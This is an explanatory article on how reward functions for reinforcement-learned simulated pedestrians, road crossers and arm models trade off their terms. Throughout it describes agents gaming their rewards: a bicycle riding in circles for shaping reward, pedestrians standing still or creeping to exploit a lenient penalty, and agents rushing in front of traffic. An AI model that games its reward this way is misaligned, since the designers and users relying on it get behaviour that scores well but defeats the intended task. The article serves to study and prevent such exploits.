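# Reward functions for simulated human-like agents: how the terms trade off and how agents exploit them

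## How a reward made of several terms works

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number at each time step, and over many attempts learns to favour actions that lead to higher numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. Researchers use this method to control simulated people, such as pedestrians in virtual crowds, drivers in simulated traffic, computer users with a modelled arm, and full bodies that walk and run. Some are background characters in games and films, while others take the place of real people in tests of, for example, how a stadium empties in an evacuation.

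A simulated human-like agent usually needs more than one aim, and the aims can conflict. A pedestrian, for example, should get to the other side, but should also walk at a believable pace and avoid bumping into people. Designers usually score each aim separately, choose how much each score counts, and add up the weighted scores. Training then searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total, which may not be the behaviour the designer intended.

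### A pedestrian crossing a square

Suppose, for example, that a simulated pedestrian has to cross a square eight metres wide. The simulation advances in steps of a twelfth of a second. At every step the pedestrian observes its own speed, the direction of the goal and the positions of the people nearby, and takes an action, such as changing speed or heading. The policy is the rule that maps the observation to the action. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the numbers inside the network so that actions with good results become more likely. An episode is one attempt at the crossing. It ends when the pedestrian reaches the goal or after 200 steps, which is about 17 seconds.

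Training does not aim at the reward of the next step alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, and most algorithms shrink the later ones by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number at or slightly below 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

A common discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. Suppose the pedestrian receives a reward of 10 for arriving. At 1.33 metres per second, a typical human walking speed, the crossing takes about 72 steps, and the reward is worth about 4.8 at the start. At 2 metres per second, it takes 48 steps, and the same reward is worth 6.2. Discounting therefore rewards walking faster, even if the designer didn't intend it.

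### Weights as exchange rates

With several terms, the reward at each step is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

Each $r_i$ is a term and each $w_i$ its weight. A task bonus rewards the agent for completing the task or a defined part of it. A guiding term rewards the agent at every step for getting closer to the goal or for being near it. Effort terms penalise energy use, muscle activation or joint torque, while comfort terms penalise strong acceleration, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) or deviation from a preferred speed. A realism term rewards behaviour that resembles recorded human behaviour. Nearly every reward for pedestrians and drivers also contains a collision penalty.

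In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) compared the rewards of earlier crowd simulations. They set their weights by starting from values in that literature and adjusting them by hand until the simulated pedestrians behaved reasonably.

| Term | Amount | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Task bonus | +10 | once, on arrival |
| Guiding term | +1 per metre gained towards the goal | every step |
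| Comfort term | −0.75 for each metre per second above or below 1.33 | every step |
| Collision penalty | −0.05 per collision | every step of contact |
| Time penalty | −0.005 | every step |

The weights work as exchange rates between the terms. Kwiatkowski and colleagues ask whether it is acceptable to arrive two seconds earlier if the risk of bumping into someone rises by 5%. People would answer differently, and the same person would answer differently when about to miss a train. Choosing the weights in the table fixes one answer. A shortcut that saves two seconds, or 24 steps, by bringing the arrival forward from step 72 to step 48 raises the value of the bonus by about 1.3, while a 5% chance of a collision that lasts a full second lowers the reward by only 0.03 on average, so these weights strongly favor the shortcut.

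Under the comfort term, a pedestrian who stands still is 1.33 metres per second below the preferred speed and loses about 1 per step, twenty times the penalty for touching somebody. Stopping for one second to let another person pass reduces the reward by about 12, more than the bonus for arriving. Pushing through in contact for that second reduces it by 0.6, plus the penalty for any speed lost in the bump. It seems unlikely that anyone would choose this trade-off deliberately, and it is hard to notice in a list of five coefficients.

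The effect of a weight also depends on how often its term applies. A penalty of 0.01 at each of 200 steps adds up to 2, the same as a single penalty of 2. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the 200 small penalties together are worth about 0.87 at the start of the episode, while the single penalty is worth 2 if it falls on the first step and 0.27 if it falls on the last. Running the simulation at twice as many steps per second also doubles the total of every per-step penalty, unless the weights shrink to match. Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* by multiplying their energy and speed terms by the length of the step.

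Units can mislead in the same way. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues give a simulated humanoid robot a reward with a weight of 10 on matching the commanded velocity and 0.0001 on the square of the joint torques. At a combined torque of 100 newton metres, the square is 10,000, so even this small weight produces a penalty of 1, a tenth of the top score for velocity.

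Only the ratios between the weights matter, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change how policies rank. Changing a ratio can have an abrupt effect. In a simplified model with one walker and no obstacles, Kwiatkowski and colleagues varied the weight of the comfort term and computed the speed that earned the most reward. The best speed was the maximum of 2 metres per second until the weight reached about 0.09, when it jumped to the preferred speed of 1.33 metres per second. When they squared the deviation from the preferred speed, the change became gradual. Without the squaring, a designer who adjusts the weight in small steps could see no effect for a long time and then a large change in walking speed.

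### Sparse rewards and the bicycle that rode in circles

A reward is sparse if it is zero at almost every step, and dense if it provides information at almost every step. The task bonus alone is sparse. A pedestrian that starts by moving randomly may wander for 200 steps without touching the goal, and it then has nothing to learn from in that episode.

An early example shows how slowly an agent can learn when its only reward is a punishment for failing. In a Danish article for lay readers, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, Randløv (1998) described an agent that learned to balance on a simulated bicycle and was punished only when the bicycle fell over. At each step the agent received the lean of the bicycle, the angle of the handlebars, and how fast each was changing, and it could turn the handlebars or shift its weight. In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride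 was seven metres. On average the agent needed about 500 falls before it could stay up for 1,000 seconds. Randløv attributes this to the punishment coming late. If the agent steers a little to one side, a little to the other, back again, and then falls, it can't tell from the punishment which movement was at fault.

Guiding terms are meant to solve this problem. If each metre of progress earns a reward of 1, the pedestrian on the square gets useful feedback from the first step, even in an episode where it never reaches the goal. Adding such terms to a reward is called reward shaping.

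The best-known failure of shaping involves the same bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) went on to give the agent the harder task of balancing while driving to a goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts that the agent, when rewarded for moving towards the goal, rode in small circles and collected reward endlessly. The 2024 paper also mentions a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

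Riding in circles can bring the bicycle more reward than reaching the goal. Suppose the reward is 1 for each metre of approach and 0 for moving away, with a bonus of 10 for arriving. On a circle ten metres across, far from the goal, the bicycle gets about ten metres closer during half of each lap and loses no reward during the other half. Each lap therefore adds about 10, as much as the bonus, and the bicycle can keep circling until the episode ends. Arriving ends the episode, so no more reward can follow.

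Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, did the same calculation for an agent on a 9×9 grid, with a bonus for every approach and no penalty for retreat. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and earns about 0.118 per cycle. Repeating the cycle indefinitely at $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a discounted return of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. None of the agents in their 20 training runs with this kind of bonus learned the task.

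### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that a guiding term must have to avoid this. The designer first chooses a potential $\Phi$, a function that assigns a number to every state $s$, where a state is a complete description of the situation at one moment. For the pedestrian, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, the guiding term is

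$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The theorem is that adding $F$ to any reward does not change the optimal policy (the one with the highest expected return). This holds for every choice of $\Phi$, even a bad one.

The reason becomes visible when one adds up the guiding terms over an episode. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, because the discount factor multiplies it once. The two $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ cancel. The same happens at every later step, and after $T$ steps only the ends remain:

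$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The thesis *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares the potential to a topographic map, and the comparison fits the bicycle well. Going uphill adds reward, going downhill subtracts as much, and a rider who returns to the same spot has gained almost nothing.

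Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any guiding term not derived from a potential makes a worse policy optimal in some environments. Such a term is therefore unsafe without further knowledge of the environment. They traced several well-known "bugs" of shaping to terms of this kind.

The guarantee covers only the best policy, and an agent spends most of its training far from it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials on a grid where a line of lava with one gap separates the agent from the goal, and where stepping into the lava ends the episode without reward. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning. One based on straight-line distance did not detectably improve on the sparse reward, and it more than doubled the number of deaths early in training. The extra deaths occur because the potential runs from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal but must also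 be 0 in the lava, since the episode ends there. Halfway across, a step into the lava therefore earns about 0.5 at once, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over the whole episode this difference cancels and the lava is never the better choice, but an agent that still acts almost at random has not yet learned this.

Many designers also leave $\gamma$ out of the formula and reward the plain change in distance, as in the table above. Circling still earns almost nothing, because moving away loses as much reward as approaching gains, but the exact guarantee no longer holds. Compared with the exact formula, the plain version adds a penalty of $(1-\gamma)$ times the remaining distance at every step, which gives the agent a hidden incentive to hurry. For a pedestrian eight metres from the goal, this penalty is 0.08 per step, sixteen times the explicit time penalty in the table.

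Jeon and colleagues dropped $\gamma$ deliberately because it made training unstable. Their experiment is good evidence of how much the potential form helps on a complicated body. They trained the humanoid to run with three extra terms, for an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 metres and regular leg joints. At every step the robot earned the score itself in the direct version, and only the change in the score in the potential version. The potential version learned hardly any faster, but it tolerated changes to the weights far better when they varied each one from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value. With a high direct weight, the robot perfected the extra term but ran worse. The term for an upright torso did the most damage, since a running body naturally leans and sways. Even at the tuned weights, the direct version held the body at 0.596 metres on average, almost exactly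 the height in the formula, while the potential version settled at 0.639.

Potentials do not solve every problem of reward design. A collision penalty or an effort term is meant to change the best policy, which a term in potential form cannot do. The theorem also assumes that the designer cares about the discounted return. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that this is false for walking, where the designer cares about the energy spent on the whole route and the last metre counts as much as the first.

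### Human-likeness, proxies and reward hacking

A potential preserves the designer's original reward, but for simulated people that reward is itself doubtful. The agent is usually meant to behave like a human, and nobody has a formula for that. In 2023 Kwiatkowski and colleagues found no metric in the literature that specifically measures human-likeness. They used low energy consumption as a proxy, hypothesizing that people tend to move in ways that save energy, and acknowledged that this ignores long-term goals and subtler interactions between people.

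Part of the difficulty is that human behaviour is not the best solution to any simple problem. In the 2022 experiments, Kwiatkowski and colleagues placed simulated pedestrians on a circle and sent each to the opposite side. Agents with better information about their neighbours found perfectly symmetrical paths. Agents with cruder perception scored lower, but their paths varied more and looked more realistic. So if a reward leaves out human-likeness, optimising it better can make the behaviour less human. People also differ from one another, so a formula with a single best answer would be wrong even if it described the average person exactly.

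Without a formula for how human a trajectory looks, designers can learn a reward term from recorded data. Xu and Karamouzas, whose work both crowd papers discuss, trained a model on real pedestrian trajectories to score how human a simulated one looks, and added that score to the reward. The standard for human-likeness then comes from the model and is limited to what its training data contain.

In all these cases the agent optimises a proxy reward, a stand-in for what the designers want. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but fails to do what the designers intended. Skalse and colleagues formalised the idea in 2022, but the circling bicycle is an earlier example, since its policy scored well on the reward as written and was useless for getting anywhere. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report similar "bicycle-like" behaviour in simulated pedestrians. With a comfort term that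 penalised any departure from the preferred speed but ignored direction, agents lengthened their routes to avoid slowing down.

An agent may behave oddly because it is hacking the reward, or because training has stalled at a mediocre policy even though a sensible one would score higher. Better training may fix a stalled agent, but it will only make a hacking agent better at hacking. Telling the two apart requires comparing the reward the odd behaviour receives with the reward the intended behaviour would have received.

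### Many people from one policy

People differ, so a crowd of identical agents is unrealistic even if each agent is convincing on its own. In reward conditioning, the designer draws the weights, or other constants in the reward, at random for each agent during training and includes them in the policy's observations. A single network then learns a range of styles, and after training the designer can set the values by hand to obtain a hurried pedestrian or a cautious one. Panayiotou and colleagues varied the weights between agents to produce different personalities. Kwiatkowski and colleagues gave each pedestrian its own energy constants, which determine the speed at which walking takes the least energy. The policy must observe these values because otherwise the network would receive the same input for two agents in the same situation with different rewards, and it could only learn a compromise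 between them.

The other people in the scene also need a policy, and in self-play they use the one being trained. The pedestrians of Kwiatkowski and colleagues all share one network, though each acts on its own observations and collects its own reward. This takes little computation and spares the designer from writing rules for the bystanders. But each agent adapts to copies of itself, so a habit such as always passing on the left can work perfectly among copies and fail with anyone else. How the terms trade off also changes during training, because the risk of cutting through a group depends on whether the others step aside, and they are learning at the same time.

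## Pedestrians rewarded for saving energy

In the 2023 paper, Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried to replace most of the hand-tuned weights in crowd rewards with a quantity from biomechanics, the energy a person uses to walk. Their hypothesis that people save energy came from 2010 work on crowds by Guy and colleagues. A designer would then not have to decide how a second of delay compares with a one-metre detour, because both use energy and a model of walking gives the amounts. But when the reward contained little else, the agents learned to stand still.

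### What a metre of walking costs

For a time step of length $\Delta t$, the model gives the energy per kilogram of body mass as

$$E = (e_s + e_w v^2)\,\Delta t$$

where $v$ is the walking speed. The constant $e_s = 2.23$ is the energy, in joules per kilogram, that a person uses each second just by standing. The constant $e_w = 1.26$ determines how fast the cost rises with speed. At 1 metre per second, a walker uses 2.23 + 1.26 = 3.49 joules per kilogram every second.

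The best speed is the one that makes a metre cheapest. A metre takes $1/v$ seconds, so it costs $e_s/v + e_w v$. The first part falls as the walker speeds up, because the walk takes less time, and the second part rises. The sum is smallest where the two parts are equal:

$$v^* = \sqrt{e_s/e_w} \approx 1.33 \text{ m/s}, \qquad \text{cost per metre} = 2\sqrt{e_s e_w} \approx 3.35 \text{ J/kg}$$

At the best speed, a 70-kilogram person uses about 235 joules per metre. Walking at that speed uses 4.46 joules per kilogram each second, exactly twice the 2.23 used when standing.

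The formula ignores the effort of changing speed, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues extended it. They treat the walker as a body that pushes against drag:

$$E = (e_s + |\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a} + e_w \mathbf{v}_0\cdot\mathbf{v}|)\,\Delta t$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_0$ is the velocity in the previous step, $\mathbf{v}$ the new velocity and $\mathbf{a}$ the acceleration. At constant velocity this gives the same result as before. Speeding up uses extra energy equal to the kinetic energy gained. Going from a standstill to 1.33 metres per second takes about 0.9 joules per kilogram, as much as walking 26 centimetres. A walker who stops pushing slows down gradually and saves energy, but braking harder than that uses energy again.

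### Why saving energy leads to standing still

An episode in the 2023 experiments lasts at most 200 steps of 0.1 seconds, or 20 seconds. An agent disappears when it touches its goal and uses no energy after that. Standing still for the whole episode uses 2.23 × 20 = 44.6 joules per kilogram, while walking $d$ metres at the best speed uses $3.35\,d$. The two are equal at about 13.3 metres. If the goal is farther away than that, an agent uses the least energy by standing still. A longer time limit would increase this distance but slow training.

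Even when the goal is close, an untrained agent may never learn that walking to it is better than standing still. Suppose the goal is five metres away, so that walking there incurs a total penalty of 16.8 and standing still incurs 44.6. The agent starts with random movements and usually misses the goal, so it is penalized for the full 20 seconds and for its movement. It hasn't learned how to shorten the episode, but it can reduce the penalty by slowing down, so training slows it until it stops. Standing still is a local optimum, meaning that any small change makes the policy worse even though a much better policy exists.

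Discounting causes a different problem, which better training cannot solve. A discounted bonus makes agents hurry, as in the earlier example of the square. Discounting energy use has the opposite effect, because a slow walker postpones part of its energy use to a time when it counts for less. If the goal is ten metres away, the total energy use is 33.5 for walking there at the best speed and 44.6 for standing. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the totals become 23.6 for walking and 19.3 for standing. Walking more slowly lowers the total only to 21.7, at the best constant speed of about 0.75 metres per second, so standing still is the best policy for this goal. For a goal five metres away, walking is better than standing, but the best speed is about 1.1 metres per second, compared with 1.33 without discounting.

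Kwiatkowski and colleagues separated the effect of discounting from that of the local optimum experimentally. They first trained agents to navigate with another reward, then switched to the energy reward. These agents already knew how to reach their goals, so difficulty finding the goals could not explain a failure. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no penalty for failing to arrive, they got worse until they stood still for the whole episode, with or without a bonus for arriving. Without discounting, they performed as well as agents trained on the full reward.

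That last result may depend on the good start. Trained agents in this scenario used about 50 joules per kilogram by the simple formula, while standing still would have used about 45 with the typical constants. But an agent that already walks at the best speed uses more energy if it slows down slightly, so small changes during training would not have led it to stand still.

### A guiding term of the right size

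The solution was a guiding term. Its size comes from the energy model: each metre gained earns $2\sqrt{e_s e_w}$, or 3.35, exactly what a metre costs at the best speed. For an agent that walks straight towards the goal, the reward per second becomes

$$r = -e_s - e_w v^2 + 2\sqrt{e_s e_w}\,v = -\left(\sqrt{e_s} - \sqrt{e_w}\,v\right)^2 = -e_w\,(v^* - v)^2$$

This reward is minus a perfect square, so it is zero at the best speed and negative at every other speed. A pedestrian now loses 2.23 per second by standing still, 0.14 by walking at 1 metre per second, and 0.56 by walking at 2 metres per second.

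The formula also shows why the discount factor no longer affects the best speed. An agent that walks at 1.33 metres per second receives zero at every step, so its total is zero under any discounting. At any other constant speed, the reward at every step is negative, and discounting can bring it closer to zero but can't make it positive.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues reached the result another way, by differentiating the discounted return. They found that this is the only weight for which the best speed does not depend on the discount factor. Any weight above half this value makes walking at 1.33 metres per second better than standing, but the best speed then varies with the discount factor unless the weight is exactly this value.

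For an agent that can move in any direction, the loss is $e_w$ times the squared difference between its velocity and a velocity of 1.33 metres per second straight towards the goal. Walking sideways at that speed loses 4.46 per second, twice as much as standing still.

The proof covers a single walker on a clear, straight path. In a crowd, an agent sometimes has to wait or step aside and lose some reward, and discounting makes it prefer to take that loss later. The rewards in the experiments also included a bonus for arriving, which gives the agents a reason to hurry. The invariance is therefore only approximate in crowds, where it would be most useful.

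### Comparing rewards in five scenarios

Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested their rewards in five scenes:

- **Circle:** 40 agents start on a circle with obstacles in the middle and walk to the opposite side.
- **Crossing:** 50 agents walk through two corridors that meet at a right angle.
- **Corridor:** 50 agents start at the two ends of a corridor and walk past each other.
- **Car:** 20 agents have to wait for a large moving obstacle to clear their way.
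- **Choke:** 20 agents pass through a narrow opening in a wall.

They trained eight times with each reward in each scene. All rewards included the bonus for arriving and a collision penalty.

The measure used to compare the results, Energy+, is the energy an agent used, including energy for acceleration, plus a penalty if the agent had not arrived by the end. The penalty estimates the energy the agent would have needed to cover the remaining distance at its own average speed towards the goal, with a minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second. Without the penalty, agents could have scored well by stopping halfway.

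The main reward was a curriculum, meaning it changed during training. For the first 200 steps, the agents received the guiding term and a penalty for walking faster than the best speed. After that, the energy terms and the penalty for not arriving replaced the speed penalty. The table gives the average Energy+ for the main variants (lower is better).

| Reward | Circle | Crossing | Corridor | Car | Choke |
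|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curriculum ending in energy | 58.2 | 66.4 | 77.6 | 111.0 | 95.0 |
| Same, without the penalty for not arriving | 59.2 | 65.8 | 63.3 | 95.6 | 114.8 |
| Energy with acceleration, from the start | 74.6 | 73.6 | 96.2 | 85.1 | 105.6 |
| Energy without acceleration, from the start | 67.1 | 81.3 | 102.8 | 108.3 | 106.4 |
| Energy without acceleration or guiding term | 459.5 | 454.0 | 450.7 | 463.3 | 460.3 |
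| Guiding term and preferred speed in any direction | 60.1 | 81.0 | 68.4 | 126.3 | 276.6 |
| Guiding term and penalty for speeding | 58.6 | 88.5 | 98.7 | 119.7 | 130.0 |

Without the guiding term, the agents stood still in every scene. Energy use accounts for only about 45 of the 460 points. The rest comes from the penalty, which at 0.1 metres per second adds 22.4 joules per kilogram for each remaining metre.

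Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that energy-based rewards consistently outperform earlier ones. The table supports this clearly in the crossing and choke scenes, but in the circle the simple penalty for speeding did as well as the curriculum. In the corridor, the reward for a preferred speed beat the main curriculum, and only the curriculum without the penalty for not arriving did better. The comparison also favours energy rewards because it measures energy.

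Starting with a simpler reward and switching to energy with acceleration during training gave better results than using energy with acceleration from the start in every scene except the car scene. The reason is clearest in the circle, where agents must coordinate in a crowded centre. An agent that collides there must use energy to get moving again, so collisions lower its reward further and it learns more slowly. With the simpler reward, agents first learned to reach their goals, and they kept that ability after the switch.

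As expected, the acceleration penalty made the agents accelerate less. In the circle, it halved their average acceleration from 0.679 to 0.339 metres per second squared. They used about 50 joules per kilogram by the simple formula both with and without the penalty, so the smoother movement did not make the rest of the walk less efficient.

### Detours, creeping and rushing

How much agents gain from detours when a comfort term ignores direction can be calculated from the energy model. A term that squares the deviation from the preferred speed, scaled to the same units, equals the energy term plus 3.35 for every metre walked in any direction. At 1.33 metres per second, this bonus cancels the energy penalty for walking. An agent stuck behind a crowd therefore loses nothing by walking in a small loop at that speed, but loses 2.23 for each second it waits. Under the energy reward with the guiding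 term, it would lose 4.46 per second by looping, so waiting is better. This may be why the reward for preferred speed did so badly in the choke scene, where agents have to wait their turn.

In one variant, Kwiatkowski and colleagues removed the guiding term and the bonus, and penalised agents that didn't reach the goal by 3.35 for every remaining metre, as if they could have walked the rest at the best speed without obstruction. The agents learned to exploit this generous estimate by approaching the goal slowly.

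Suppose the goal is 15 metres away. With the simple energy formula and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent loses 30.2 in reward by walking there at the best speed, and 25.5 by walking just fast enough to arrive in time. It loses only 24.2, including the penalty, by creeping at 0.41 metres per second, which leaves it almost seven metres short. The penalty comes after 200 steps, when discounting has reduced it to 13% of its value. Without discounting, the agent would lose 71.6 by creeping and 50.3 by walking at the best speed, so creeping is worthwhile only with both the generous estimate and the discounting.

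Basing the estimate on the agent's own average speed makes creeping less attractive. At 0.41 metres per second, the penalty for each metre left to the goal is then 5.9 instead of 3.35. Agents with this penalty but no guiding term could still navigate to some extent, but they reached the goal much less often than agents with the full reward. With the guiding term, the choice between the two estimates made little difference in the circle and choke scenes. The agent then receives 3.35 for each metre as it walks, so it has little reason to stop short of the goal.

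In the car scene, agents with the penalty for speeding learned to rush in front of the moving obstacle before it could hit them. That reward gives nothing for waiting and more for earlier progress, and it barely penalises walking slightly too fast because the penalty squares the excess speed. Agents that minimised energy from the start waited for the obstacle to pass or set off behind it. The acceleration term seems to have mattered, since the score was 85.1 with it and 108.3 without it.

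The curriculum failed in this scene because its first stage taught the agents to rush. After the switch, waiting would have scored better, but the agents could not change gradually from passing in front of an obstacle to passing behind it. The remaining rushing therefore came from stalled training, whereas creeping exploited the reward.

### Whether the cheapest walk is a human one

Saving energy is a reasonable first approximation of how people walk. It predicts a typical speed close to the one people choose, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite work by Bruneau and colleagues which suggests that people who avoid a collision tend to take the path that uses the least energy. But energy use differs little between ordinary walking speeds. Anywhere between 1.0 and 1.77 metres per second, walking a metre takes at most 4% more energy than at the most efficient speed, so a small difference in any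 other reward term can determine whether a stroll or a brisk walk earns the higher reward.

The 2022 study also showed that low energy use can be a sign of failure. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues raised the collision penalty to 20 in a crossing with 50 agents, most agents stood still, so energy use fell to the lowest level of all the penalties they tried. Walking through one of the 20-metre corridors takes about 67 joules per kilogram, and standing still uses less energy than that in any episode shorter than 30 seconds. In other runs, one group walked efficiently while the other stayed where it was. Energy use was again very low, but only half of the agents reached their goals.

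A stronger test is to compare simulated walkers with recorded people. Xu and Karamouzas (2021), in *Human-Inspired Multi-Agent Navigation using Knowledge Distillation*, did this for their own agents and for ORCA, a geometric method in which each agent picks a velocity that avoids collisions. In a corridor with 20 agents, all agents reached their goals under both methods, with almost the same energy efficiency (0.36 and 0.35). But when both methods reproduced a recorded scene on a university campus, the ORCA agents' speeds, turns and distances deviated more from those of the real students, so similar energy efficiency does not guarantee equally human-like movement.

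### Learning from recorded walkers

Xu and Karamouzas used the campus recordings for the reward as well. They first trained a network to predict the velocity a real pedestrian would choose in a given situation. During reinforcement learning, an agent earned more reward the closer the velocity it chose was to this prediction. This realism term had a weight of 0.02. A comfort term with a weight of 0.08 rewarded the agent for walking towards its goal at 1.3 metres per second. The agent also received a bonus for arriving and a penalty for collisions.

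The realism term did not work on its own. In a circle of 20 agents, the network that imitated pedestrians brought only 40% to their goals, because the recordings contained too few of the situations that agents get into. Agents rewarded for resembling this network, without the comfort term, did worse on success, detours and energy efficiency than agents with both terms. With both, practically all agents in the circle reached their goals.

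The comfort term is closely related to the energy reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that the squared difference between the agent's velocity and its preferred velocity towards the goal equals the energy cost minus the guiding term, apart from a constant factor. So Xu and Karamouzas's agents learned basic navigation from a form of energy reward and style from the recordings.

When two agents walked straight towards each other, ORCA left them standing face to face in the middle. Agents trained only to arrive quickly without collisions turned aside earlier than people do. Agents with the realism term followed the recorded paths more closely, and in a circle of six they varied both speed and direction, as people did.

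However, the model learned what human walking looks like only from people who were heading somewhere. Before training, Xu and Karamouzas removed pedestrians who stood still or strolled without a clear goal. They trained it on 300 of the 434 people in the recordings.

*CEDRL* (2025) covers the behaviour that such a selection leaves out, like talking in a group or wandering around a park, and combines reinforcement learning with examples of crowds. *Learning Crowd Motion Dynamics with Crowds* (2024) uses people's votes on simulated crowds instead of a formula for natural movement. An optimisation method chooses the training settings based on those votes.

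### Crowds with adjustable personalities

In *Heterogeneous Crowd Simulation using Parametric Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Haworth and colleagues modelled differences between people by training one policy for a whole crowd and giving each agent its own parameters, such as a preferred speed. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues note, this preferred speed is also the highest speed an agent can reach. Agents tend to hurry, so the cap makes it easy to obtain the desired speed, but it also prevents them from walking a little faster to catch a train.

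*CCP* (Panayiotou, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2022) applied reward conditioning to four weights, for seeking goals, avoiding collisions, forming groups and looking at points of interest such as museum exhibits.

Before weighting, an agent receives 1 for arriving at its goal and 0.001 for each step in a group. The goal weight ranges from 0.1 to 1.8, and the grouping weight from −3 to 5. For the most sociable agent with the least interest in its goal, arriving is worth 0.1 and each step in a group 0.005, so 20 steps in a group earn as much as arriving. The agent therefore has an incentive to stay where it is. The same behaviour ruined the energy reward, but here the designers want it as a believable personality.

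The system also contains a small version of the loophole behind the circling bicycle. An agent earns 0.00075 for a step towards its goal and loses only 0.00025 for a step away. Even with a time penalty of 0.00015 per step, an agent walking back and forth gains 0.0002 every two steps. It would need 10,000 steps to match the bonus for arriving, and this holds for every personality because the same weight multiplies all these amounts. The loophole is therefore harmless in practice, but a smaller bonus or a larger reward for progress could make it a problem.

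Panayiotou and colleagues made the weights adjustable partly because fixed weights are hard to balance. A very high collision penalty can make agents hesitate and never arrive, while a very high goal reward can make them run into others. Users can correct the balance after training, and the researchers report that the policy also handles weights outside the training ranges.

### Crossing a road in front of traffic

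The most detailed recent example is a pedestrian among cars, for whom saving energy is a minor concern. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to cross roads in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. The agent can stop, walk, run or step back.

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Being hit by a vehicle | −120 |
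| Time | −0.02 per 0.1 seconds |
| Vehicle within 3 metres | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Progress | +0.05 per 1% of the crossing |

The penalties for running and stepping back come from the same idea as the energy model, that people prefer speeds at which covering a metre takes little effort. But Wang and colleagues reduced this idea to two fixed penalties, and neither applies to standing still. Only the time penalty and the loss of the bonus discourage the agent from waiting forever.

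In 10,000 test episodes, the agent crossed successfully in 82.3%, failed to cross within a minute in 10.2%, and was hit in 7.5%. The standard CARLA pedestrian was hit in 23.3%. A collision rate of 7.5% is still far above that of real pedestrians, and the reward helps to explain it. Training used a discount factor of 0.99. Even if the discount applies only once per decision, every 0.3 seconds, a ten-second wait reduces the bonus from 40 to about 29. Counting only the bonus, the time penalty and a seemingly cautious collision penalty of three times the bonus, the agent does better to cross at once with an 8% risk of being hit than to wait ten seconds for a safe gap. Few people would take that risk to save ten seconds.

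Much of the human-like behaviour comes from the limits of the agent's body and senses. It sees only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, estimates their distance with errors, and reacts with an average delay of 0.35 seconds. With these limits, the agent hesitated more in dense traffic and sometimes turned back halfway. For a given arrival time, it was also more likely to cross in front of a faster car, as people in experiments were.

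The evidence that the agent becomes impatient is weaker. Wang and colleagues offered it the same gap repeatedly and found that the share of trials in which it had crossed increased with waiting time. But this share is cumulative, so it would increase even if the agent accepted each gap with the same small probability. They also compared the agent with people mainly by checking whether each effect had the same direction, and have not yet tested which behaviour depends on which reward term.

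Wang and colleagues prevented one likely exploit before training began. Cars in the simulator can be set to give way to pedestrians, and an agent could learn to step out and rely on this, so they switched the setting off. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (2025) describes a similar precaution for a robot that learns to move through a crowd. The simulated pedestrians cannot perceive the robot, so it cannot learn to force them out of its way. In both cases the researchers changed the environment and not the reward. With the setting off, the pedestrian agent doesn't encounter cars that give way, as it would in real traffic. When Wang and colleagues continued training in slower traffic where cars often gave way, the agent ran and stepped back less and crossed more smoothly.

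## Simulated computer users with a muscle-driven arm

A simulated computer user has to move its own arm, whereas the simulated pedestrians choose a speed and a direction and the simulator moves them. To press a button with a finger, the policy must contract the right muscles at the right moments. Researchers in human-computer interaction train such agents as a way to test keyboards, touchscreens and virtual-reality controls before recruiting people.

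Selder, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to find which reward terms such an agent needs and how carefully a designer has to set their weights. A single training run can take 12 to 72 hours, so few designers compare many reward functions, and they rarely report the ones that failed.

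### The arm and its tasks

Twenty-six muscles move the arm's five joints, three in the shoulder and one each at the elbow and wrist. At every step the policy receives an image of the scene, the state of the arm and touch feedback, then sets a command for each muscle. The simulation framework, User-in-the-Box, comes from *Breathing life into biomechanical user models* (2022) by Ikkala and colleagues. Earlier simulations had often turned the joints directly and given the agent perfect knowledge of its surroundings.

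The arm has 26 muscles and five joints, so many combinations of muscle commands move the finger along the same path. A reward that depends only on the finger is the same for all of them, which is the traditional reason for adding an effort term.

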